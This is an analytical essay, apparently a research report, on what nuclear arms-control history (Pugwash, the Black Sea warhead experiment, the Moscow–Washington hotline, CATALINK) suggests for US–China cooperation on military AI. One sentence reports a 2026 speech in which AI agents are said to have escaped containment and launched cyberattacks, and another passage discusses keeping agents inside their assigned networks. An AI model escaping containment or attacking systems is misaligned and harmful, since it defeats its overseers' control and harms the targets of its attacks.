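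Rand would rather set up a separate group that includes AI specialists and give it narrow technical questions, such as how to use AI on satellite images to check that states keep an agreement. The group could pass its conclusions to the diplomats later. The model is a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, set up under another treaty. Rand acknowledges that those experts still have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and concludes that the new group should begin with narrower terms.

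The Future of Life Institute wants the five nuclear powers to discuss AI in NC3 regularly in their official talks. It observes that governments have discussed nuclear risks and military AI in separate meetings, but not the connection between them. Gryazin agrees that the five should use their existing process, and suggests that they discuss human control, how to report incidents, and how to treat AI assessments in warning systems. Both have a point, because a separate group can study a problem for years without anyone in authority having to act on it. The Normandy initiative was much like the group Rand proposes, and its framework has had no visible effect on the five governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, cannot commit governments either.

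In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose that AI specialists also do more of the technical work of arms control. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and their main argument concerns verification. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent tool for AI. Such a tool would have to show all sides what a model might do, and nuclear experts are unlikely to invent one by themselves.

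This conflicts with Rand's position less than the word "lead" suggests. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures. Like Rand, they want AI specialists to work out the technical questions before diplomats negotiate. Rand disagrees mainly with those who want the nuclear powers to start official talks now.

The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, so its members made no joint commitment on AI. But the preparatory meetings had been getting more contentious for years, and the conference might well have failed with or without any discussion of AI.

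Rand suggests starting with software that counts missile launchers in satellite images for treaty inspectors, but the same software could find those launchers for an attacker, and China might object to helping improve it. Still, a technical group on this subject would have image analysts and nuclear specialists discussing one of the abilities that most threaten mobile missiles. Hardly any of the meetings since 2022 have done this.

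## Exchanges between scientists of rival states since 1957

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists discussed which technologies threatened each other's nuclear forces and how to check what the other side had, although their governments were hostile to each other. Most of these scientists held no government post.

The longest-running of these exchanges began in July 1957, when 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to meet and discuss how to prevent nuclear war. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, who had a lodge in Pugwash, paid for the meeting and insisted on holding it there. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs still take place, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who co-founded them.

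The Pugwash conferences cost very little. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American branch thought it needed $50,000 in 1963, or about $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years managed on about half that. The scientists later dropped Eaton as a funder because his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made them an easy target for anticommunists, and they then struggled to replace his money.

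### Who attended Pugwash

Pugwash participants attended as individuals, and most meetings were off the record. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) credits this approach with opening channels to "the highest levels of government".

In practice, governments influenced who took part and what they did. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses research on six countries' Pugwash groups. Communist Party control prevented Czechoslovak scientists from taking part independently, and the Chinese government directed its delegation. In the early 1960s, the US State Department also barred advisers to the US arms control agency from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. At other times, American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, which made them more interesting to the Soviets.

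Pugwash's harshest American critics called it a Communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

### The test ban of 1963

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but could not agree on how to detect underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, but the Soviets suspected they would spy. British Pugwash (2025) recounts that American and Soviet scientists developed an alternative to inspectors at a Pugwash meeting in 1962. Sealed "black boxes" of instruments would record tremors inside each country without foreign staff.

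Khrushchev soon took up the idea, and in December 1962 he offered President Kennedy three unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes," on Soviet territory. But the two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, which they could enforce without black boxes.

British Pugwash says that the meeting and the discussions after it influenced the treaty. According to Karnofsky, people deeply involved in the negotiations also gave Pugwash direct credit. The discussions may well have helped keep the talks going, but the negotiators succeeded by leaving out the problem the scientists had tried to solve.

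### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

Pugwash has a better claim to credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each superpower to two missile defence sites, reduced to one in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

American scientists had two arguments against missile defences. If one side built interceptors, the other's cheapest response would be to build more warheads. In a crisis, defences would work best against the few missiles that survived a first strike, so each side would have a reason to strike first. The second argument was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose armed forces still planned to pre-empt an American attack.

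*Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes conversations in 1964 in which the Americans also argued that defences would not work against a determined adversary. Jack Ruina was among those who made this argument that year. He had recently run the Pentagon agency responsible for missile defence research, so he knew the weaknesses of missile defence well.

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* tests the claim that such conversations led to the treaty, relying largely on the historian Matthew Evangelista's work. There is good evidence that the conversations changed minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Those meetings took place outside the main conferences, but the scientists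 knew each other well enough to hold them because of Pugwash.

It is harder to show that the scientists then changed their government's policy. They had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to the few others who made the decision. Soviet leaders were also interested in the meetings, and took notice when a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence at a 1967 conference and a Soviet military official argued against them. But very little record exists of any scientist making the case for limits to the leaders directly. In June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument for limits when President Johnson and his defence secretary presented it to him at a summit in New Jersey.

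Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, and they may have concluded that missile defences would never work, so they would lose little by giving them up. Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely: Soviet leaders had reached this conclusion and would have signed regardless, or they were still optimistic about the technology and needed the scientists to dissuade them. Given those odds, Rani's description of the treaty as a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy is too confident. There is perhaps an even chance that the scientists made the difference, which is still remarkable for such a small budget.

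Historians may never have much better evidence about Pugwash. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the meetings among the obstacles to research. Rotblat himself wrote many of the earlier histories. Evangelista gained access to the Soviet archives, but one of the most valuable documents he found there was a 1972 report that the head of the Soviet Pugwash group wrote to persuade the government to keep supporting it.

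The evidence supports modest descriptions of Pugwash's role better than the claim that it laid the treaties' foundations. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits it with "useful background roles" in preparing the treaties, and a book by Christiansen and Simonen (2025) refers to its "modest impact on world politics".

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe because he feared that allied troops or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission. The United States also stood to gain if the Soviet Union fitted them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit America or its allies.

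In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, disclosed the existence of the locks on US nuclear weapons in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. He explained what the locks were for and why a nuclear power should want them. The United States kept the circuits and codes secret because they would have helped someone bypass a lock.

The Soviet Union later had its own locks on nuclear weapons. Its leaders had always kept tight control over these weapons and might have developed the locks anyway, so the speech's effect is uncertain. The disclosure went no further because more detailed help would have meant discussing the insides of a warhead.

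*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Ding, compares cases in which the United States did or did not help Russia and China with nuclear safety. Ding finds that complex technologies are much harder to share than simple ones, because the two sides have to work closely together and each risks exposing secrets. A lock is easy to share, since a competent engineer who knows it is possible and worthwhile can work out the rest.

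### Measuring a Soviet warhead

In March 1983, President Reagan announced a plan to make nuclear missiles obsolete by building defences against them. A group of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking their American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about missile defence, whose dangers Americans had explained to the Soviets two decades earlier. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, recalled in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, published in Physics Today, that only the federation replied directly. "We want the ABM Treaty strengthened rather than weakened," it wrote. The reply led to an invitation to Moscow from Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who became an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

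These contacts soon led to joint measurements. In July 1986, Velikhov's colleagues and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set up the first of three seismic stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, with staff from both countries. The stations did roughly what the black boxes of 1962 would have done. The following year, the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons nearby to show how sensitive the instruments were, and invited three members of Congress and some reporters to watch.

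The next project concerned cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet Union wanted to limit those with nuclear warheads, but the American government argued that nobody could verify such a limit, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors aboard. Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead. One academician claimed kilometres, while a joint American–Soviet study estimated tens of metres.

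On 5 July 1989, an NRDC team boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea with a gamma-ray detector. The Soviet navy had removed all but one of the ship's nuclear missiles. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) is the team leader's account. The team placed the detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The Soviets limited the measurement to 10 minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit, but the team added "setup and calibration periods" and collected about 24 minutes of data.

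*The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that the instrument clearly detected uranium and plutonium. A Soviet helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from up to 76 metres away, which supported the joint study's estimate. Two of the other Soviet instruments failed to detect the warhead. Scientists from both countries agreed that shielding would defeat these methods.

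The Soviets tried to keep the warhead's design secret. Fetter and colleagues were too confident when they wrote that the measurements revealed no sensitive design information. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory later compared the data with a library of American designs to find the best fit, and Cochran was told that they had identified the warhead as a two-stage type using highly enriched uranium. Cochran doubts that this harmed Soviet security. But Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory, had objected strongly to lending the warhead, and Gorbachev had overruled him.

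The experiment had no immediate effect on American policy. Afterwards, Cochran told General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, that the Soviets seemed willing to take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships if the Americans did too. Powell refused, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, in September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would remove such weapons from its surface ships, and Gorbachev followed in October. Neither promise involved verification, so the lack of it cannot have been the main obstacle. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, which raised fears about who controlled Soviet weapons, explains the timing better than the experiment.

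The American government never offered one of its own ships for a similar test. Cochran complained in 1989 that the government had opposed the experiment and prejudged any further research. After 1991, far fewer warheads remained at sea to measure.

### The weapons laboratories in the 1990s

Scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories first worked together in 1988, when each country let the other measure one of its underground nuclear tests. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their Russian counterparts in two closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps.

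Joint physics experiments followed, and from 1994 the laboratories ran a larger programme to prevent theft of plutonium and enriched uranium. American specialists shared methods of guarding and counting nuclear material, and helped install fences, detectors and accounting software at Russian sites. Both sides kept warhead designs to themselves. Work that had begun among private scientists also became official. The first Bush administration had told Congress that nobody could verify the dismantling of warheads. According to Cochran, the Clinton administration decided that this was possible and had the laboratories study it together.

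The programme depended on a period of Russian weakness. Russian scientists needed the money, and Washington feared they would sell their skills or materials elsewhere. As Russia recovered, its government increasingly disliked receiving aid. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the American government restricted contacts, and at the end of that year Russia declined most further help securing its nuclear material. In 2016, it suspended an agreement on joint nuclear research. By then the cooperation had lasted more than 20 years and had made much nuclear material harder to steal.

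American and Chinese laboratories also began talking in the mid-1990s. They focused on protecting nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated a joint system at a civilian research institute in Beijing. In 1999, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. That December, prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling secret data. They never charged Lee with passing secrets to China, and in 2000 they dropped all but one of the counts. By then, any contact with Chinese weapons scientists had become politically risky, and all the joint work had ended, including the work on protecting nuclear material. Some cooperation later resumed through civilian agencies, but the weapons laboratories did not restore their earlier ties.

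The Russian programme survived several spy scandals in the same years. Many officials and members of Congress thought American safety depended on it, but few thought so of the much smaller Chinese programme.

### Spying, candour and influence

Intelligence services took advantage of scientific exchanges. Evangelista identified one Soviet Pugwash participant as a KGB agent. Some months after the Black Sea experiment, Cochran learned in Moscow that the Soviets had already used the same type of helicopter to spy on American ships, and could count the unshielded warheads on deck with an error of at most one. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History* reports that, less than a year after the Soviet collapse, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to write a 2,000-page history of 715 Soviet nuclear tests.

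But an exchange would be useless if the scientists told their governments nothing. Evangelista argues that the KGB agent could have reported directly to Soviet leaders, who would then have heard the American case against missile defence. Whether scientists report to their governments matters less than whether each country is content for the other to learn what its scientists say. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to know about weapon locks, but it would not have wanted to hand over a list of weak points in its own command network. An AI exchange would need to observe the same distinction. According to the Livermore analysis, a rival with secret data of its own may learn more from a harmless-looking result than the people who shared it expect.

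Soviet delegates could not speak as freely as Americans, so it was hard to tell whether their agreement was sincere or they were following instructions. By 1967 they could at least disagree with each other in front of foreigners. Their ties to their government made them less candid but also more useful as messengers, since a state may listen to the scientists it watches closely.

Experts' influence depended heavily on who was in power. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. He may have been being polite to Pugwash's founder, so the remark alone would be weak evidence, but he also lent Velikhov a nuclear warhead over Khariton's objections. American scientists with equally good arguments failed to persuade Powell. Rani concludes that unofficial talks matter most when leaders already lean towards the policy for other reasons.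 *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of three historical cases of nuclear cooperation between great powers, describes the near-term prospects for American cooperation with Russia or China as "very dim", though not permanently so. Scientists cannot create the political conditions for cooperation, but they can have the technical work ready in case those conditions arise.

Cochran concludes that officials tend to ignore even good reports but pay attention when scientists demonstrate something in front of politicians and the press.

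### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a successor to Pugwash for a period of American–Chinese rivalry. Four computer scientists founded the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, joined later. The series consists mainly of talks among AI scientists, unlike the Normandy roundtables or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

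The members have met five times, and each meeting has produced a public statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four:

| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Calls for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Recommends red lines that AI developers should not cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Describes AI safety as a global public good |
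| Shanghai, 2025 | Addresses the risk that AI systems will not do what people intend |

The fifth took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the signatories asked governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as shared threats. A Chinese-language account from the university adds a warning that, within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to use some cyberattack methods that only states have now. This warning comes closest to the concerns of nuclear planners, who also have to worry that a third party could break into a command network and make the intrusion look like an attack by a rival state.

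The Chinese members seem to have good access to their government. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, a California nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, lists Yao among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces that institute to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s and later took part in international meetings and statements. Their concern predates the dialogues, so the dialogues can at most have strengthened it. On the Western side, Bengio told ambassadors in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

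Nobody has yet traced a government decision to the dialogues, but it would be unfair to expect one so soon, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came 15 years after the first Pugwash meeting. So far the dialogues are best known for statements on which everyone agrees, whereas Pugwash had its clearest success when scientists who disagreed met repeatedly in private until one of them changed his mind. A statement signed by both sides does not show whether anyone learned anything. The dialogues may also include private arguments like those at Pugwash, and if so, outsiders will have as much trouble judging their effect as historians have had with Pugwash.

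### Scientists and companies

Hatz lists common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, it changes fast, experts disagree about its dangers, and private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because people still learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

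The role of companies matters most for exchanges between scientists. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who contrasted government-led nuclear development with AI companies competing for primacy. Ruina could tell Soviet scientists why missile defences would fail because he had overseen the research. The four founders of the AI dialogues work at universities and understand how models work in general, but they do not know what a company's unreleased models can do unless the company tells them.

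An AI dialogue could invite company researchers, but the best-informed people on both sides might have to stay silent. In Pugwash's early years, the Soviet delegates had a similar problem, but the Americans could speak more freely. A researcher at an American AI laboratory has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and could lose their job or be sued for describing an unreleased model to a Chinese colleague. Chinese researchers also work for employers with secrets, and their government monitors what they say abroad.

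AI companies struggle to cooperate even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. An agreement to discuss secret models with a Chinese competitor would be far harder to reach, and the American government might well forbid it.

Pugwash was also slow, with eight years passing between the conversations of 1964 and the treaty of 1972. The delay did little harm, because a working missile defence was still far off and the physics did not change. An AI model, however, may be out of date within months, and so may anything scientists have agreed about its abilities. General arguments last longer, for example that a state should not let software launch nuclear weapons, or that hiding missiles is cheaper than finding them.

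Simple safety ideas may be the easiest to share. If an American AI company found a reliable way to keep its agents from leaving their assigned network, it could describe the principle publicly, as McNaughton did with the locks on nuclear weapons, without revealing how it trained the model. A Chinese company could then build its own version. Both countries would have fewer accidents to explain to each other, and the American company would lose only a small commercial advantage.

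## The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to change each other's minds, rather than the years the Pugwash scientists had, and one of their most important letters took half a day to arrive. That experience led to the Moscow–Washington hotline, the oldest direct link between nuclear rivals. The messages sent over it during a war in 1967 are public, and many are timed to the minute, so they are the best evidence of what such a link can do in a crisis.

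### The delays of October 1962

On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev offered Kennedy a way out of the crisis in a long private letter, since published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. A messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The White House received the translation at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours later. The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time, so it seems that translating the letter took a little over two hours and that sending, decoding and forwarding it took about nine.

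By the time Kennedy's advisers had drafted a reply, a harsher Soviet message had arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the Americans had to guess at Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters.

The Soviets had similar problems. Their embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through Western Union, and embassy officials later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. On 28 October, Khrushchev saved time by replying to Kennedy on Radio Moscow. Kennedy (1962) answered the broadcast the same day, explaining in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that the official text had not yet arrived.

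Thomas Schelling had suggested a direct link in 1958, and the United States proposed one at disarmament talks in Geneva in December 1962. The United States warned in its paper that a government might mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one, which is also the main worry about AI incidents today. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, to Washington's surprise, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June. It was their first bilateral arms control agreement, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The Republican Party complained in its 1964 platform that Kennedy had opened a hotline with "a sworn enemy" before opening one with a friend.

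### How the link worked

Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* summarises the memorandum, which required each government to keep the link running at all times on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each country sent four sets of teleprinters to the other. These machines typed out telegraph messages in the sending country's alphabet. The link opened on 30 August 1963.

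The hotline carried written messages and was never the "red telephone" of popular culture. The two governments chose text because live interpreters make mistakes and a spoken quarrel can escalate. Each leader wrote in their own language and the receiving side translated, so the recipients could check the sender's exact words. They also had time to think and take advice before replying.

Operators encrypted the messages with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Nobody can read such a message without the key, even with unlimited computing power. Each country delivered its keys through its embassy in the other's capital. Using this method, neither country had to reveal its more sensitive codes to the other.

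In 1988, the American terminal was in the Pentagon, where teams worked eight-hour shifts. One member looked after the equipment, and an officer fluent in Russian translated. The team normally sent the White House both the original message and the translation, but if a message warned of something like an accidental nuclear strike, it would first telephone the gist. The Americans tested the line every even hour with passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets tested it every odd hour with passages from Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* because bears are a symbol of Russia.

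The early cable was fragile. A bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a farmer in Finland ploughed through it. In 1971, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits and to use the link to report nuclear accidents and some missile launches. The satellite circuits came into service in 1978. The governments added fax machines in the 1980s and a dedicated computer network in January 2008. Since then, operators have sent the leaders' messages by email and used a chat program to coordinate.

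The link still seems to exist, though the presidents may not be using it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its own hotline project lists it among existing hotlines. In November 2024, however, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that the presidents' secure line was not in use.

### The Six-Day War of 1967

For almost four years, the hotline carried little except test messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists the aftermath of Kennedy's assassination in 1963 as its first use, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls a Soviet message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one.

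War had broken out that morning between US-backed Israel and Soviet-backed Arab states. Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, asked President Johnson to use American influence on Israel to end the fighting. The message left Moscow at 7:47 a.m. Washington time and arrived 12 minutes later. The ambassador Llewellyn Thompson recalled, in Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, that the Soviets wanted Johnson at the machine before they began. But the machine was in the Pentagon, and The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line* reports that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have the line extended to the White House. Years of hourly tests had checked the equipment, but apparently not how a message would get from it to the president.

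Johnson replied in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, promising to "exercise all our influence" to end the fighting. The next day, he complained that the Soviet press and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the war. The next Soviet message came about eight hours later, which shows that a fast link does not make the other government reply quickly.

On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was an error. American aircraft set off towards the ship, and the Soviets might have thought that the United States was joining the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* includes the message. It is perhaps the known hotline message most similar to one a government might send about an AI accident,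 because Johnson was explaining a sudden military movement before the other side had time to misread it.

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israel was still advancing in Syria. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", and warned of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". A senior official left the meeting early to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Johnson also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show determination.

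The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times of that morning's messages:

| Message from Kosygin | Sent | Reached the American terminal | Reached Johnson | Next American message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 | 9:39 |
| Second | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 | 10:58 |
| Third | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 | 11:58 |

*All times are a.m. in Washington.*

The first message reached Johnson in 17 minutes, about 40 times faster than Khrushchev's 1962 letter had reached Kennedy. Transmission took only four of those minutes, so faster equipment would have saved very little time. Translation and delivery took the other 13, and the Americans then needed another 34 to write, approve and send their answer.

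Kosygin also complained that Johnson's information about Israel halting its attacks in Syria was "not borne out". Miller observes that Johnson sometimes seemed either misinformed or dishonest, which made it harder to build confidence. A president explaining an AI accident could give the same impression if the company's first account turned out to be wrong.

Historians disagree about whether the exchange of 10 June helped. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, because it carried a threat and Johnson answered with a show of force. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, suggested the same messages may have prevented a clash. Ball has a point, since Johnson learned from the threat how seriously Moscow took the Israeli advance, and within the hour the Americans were pressuring Israel. But by then Israel had taken the Golan Heights, the territory it wanted, and was ready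 to stop, so the crisis might well have ended that day without the hotline.

### The wars of 1971, 1973 and 1979

Later American presidents sometimes used the hotline to apply pressure. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, with the Soviet Union supporting India, President Nixon warned Moscow over the hotline that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote in his memoirs that the purpose was "to keep up the pressure". Miller remarks that the link's creators did not intend this use.

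In October 1973, another war between Israel and its neighbours brought the superpowers close to a confrontation. On 23 October, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Nixon over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that the two governments had arranged. Nixon replied that the United States would take responsibility for making Israel stop. The fighting went on, and the next evening Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone if the Americans would not join it in sending troops. The Soviet ambassador read this message, the most dangerous of the war, to Kissinger over the telephone; it did not come by hotline. Kissinger and other senior officials responded by putting American forces, including nuclear forces, on higher alert around the world, and the Soviet Union did not send troops.

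A trusted ambassador with a telephone was at least as fast as the hotline, and the speed did not make either side more cautious.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to send what he described as the toughest message of his presidency. The message did not end the invasion, and Carter may not have expected it to. A leader who wants to make a threat may choose the hotline because the recipient will take it seriously.

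### Crises in which nobody used a hotline

Neither superpower used the hotline in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. Some historians take this as a sign that Moscow was not interested in preventing the war.

The hotline probably went unused in November 1983 for a different reason. NATO was holding an exercise called Able Archer, in which it practised the steps towards using nuclear weapons, and some in the Soviet Union apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. No hotline message about the exercise is known. The Soviets did not ask about it, and the Americans had little idea at the time how worried the Soviets were. A hotline can help correct such a fear only if one side raises it or the other notices it. The same thing might happen if a government wrongly believed that its missiles had been located by a rival's AI, since it would have good reason not to tell the rival how vulnerable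 it felt.

Governments have also not used their hotlines after real accidents. In March 2022, India mistakenly fired a missile into Pakistan. According to reports, Pakistan prepared to retaliate, but India did not use the hotline between them. That November, a Ukrainian missile landed in Poland, a member of NATO. American and Russian officers had a line to prevent clashes over Ukraine, but an American official said they did not use it for this incident. American officials have also complained that China does not answer calls in a crisis.

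### Whether hotlines reduce the risk of war

Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, said that the hotline had "proved invaluable in major crises". This is hard to check because neither government has released a full list of the hotline's uses, so historians can study only the cases that officials declassified or described in memoirs. Some of the best stories have weak sources. In December 1984, for example, the Soviet Union supposedly used the hotline to warn the United States that a stray missile was heading for Hamburg, before it crashed in Finland. If true, this would be a clear success, but the account seems to come from a British tabloid.

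Even a complete list of the hotline's uses would be hard to interpret, because leaders decide when to use it. Suppose that in ten crises both leaders want to avoid war, and nine end peacefully. In another ten, at least one leader is willing to fight, and six end peacefully. If only the leaders in the first ten use the hotline, 90 per cent of the crises with hotline messages end peacefully, compared with 60 per cent of the others, even if the messages make no difference. Leaders may instead save the hotline for the worst crises, which could make it look less effective than it is. Only a handful of cases are known, too few to separate these effects.

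Governments have copied the idea many times. France set up a hotline with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, and China now has lines to several neighbours. This does not necessarily show that hotlines work, because they also bring prestige and are an easy way for a government to show that it takes a danger seriously. The United States and India opened one in 2015 although they were on good terms. Miller still sees a use for that line, because American presidents have often helped to calm crises between India and Pakistan.

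A hotline can also do harm. Miller warns that a government planning an attack could use it to deceive its victim, and that speed is unhelpful when leaders need time to find a way to back down. A hotline also leaves most of the government out of the conversation. During the 1967 war, an important meeting between diplomats had no effect on the leaders' decisions because the hotline messages had overtaken it. Taylor and Bean (2022) argue in *Close Calls* that people call communication crucial to hotlines while holding several competing ideas of what communication is. Officials who see a hotline as a way to exchange facts, for example, may misjudge a rival who sees it as a way to apply pressure.

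Military staff use their direct links far more often than leaders use theirs. In 2017, American and Russian officers directing flights over Syria reportedly used their link as often as 10 or 12 times a day. They could settle small incidents without involving a president. With frequent use, the people at each end also know the procedure, and probably each other.

The leaders' hotline might be most valuable during a nuclear war. Schelling argued that the two sides would need to communicate in order to limit the war and end it. In peacetime, leaders can use an ambassador or an ordinary telephone if the hotline fails, but in a nuclear war they might have nothing else. An all-out nuclear war could kill hundreds of times as many people as a limited one, so the hotline would justify its cost many times over if it helped to stop the fighting even once.

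The existing hotline might not survive that long. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not outlast "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. The hotline's terminals are in Moscow and Washington, which would be obvious targets. Both assessments predate the present computer network, whose resilience is not publicly known.

### CATALINK

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts eight pairs with a hotline, but that may be too high. India and China agreed on theirs in 2010, but according to Miller they disagreed about the details, and the line still seemed to be pending in 2020. The line between the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries is reportedly nearly defunct. Some of the other 28 pairs, such as Britain and France, hardly need one. No hotline allows a leader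 to write to several nuclear rivals at once.

CATALINK, whose name combines "cataclysm" and "link", is a design for a hotline that could connect all nine states and still work during a war. The idea came from a 2019 workshop at Stanford University, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, proposed a new approach based on simple, secure software. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) set out the first design, and the Institute for Security and Technology now leads the project.

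The design has three parts. A leader types a message on a small device called the Puck and chooses one or more recipients. The Broker then searches for the quickest safe route, which might be a satellite, a commercial network, a fibre-optic cable or a radio band. If all of these fail, the Broker uses the ROCCS, a network of always-on relays that can pass messages to one another over several kinds of radio signal. The recipient confirms the sender's identity with an encryption key, translates the message and can reply at once.

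The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) lists four faults of older hotlines:

- rival states do not trust each other enough to invest in them
- the technology is unreliable, and some nuclear states lack an effective link
- officials have no agreed definition of a hotline or of when to use one
- each link connects only two states, although a future nuclear crisis would probably involve more

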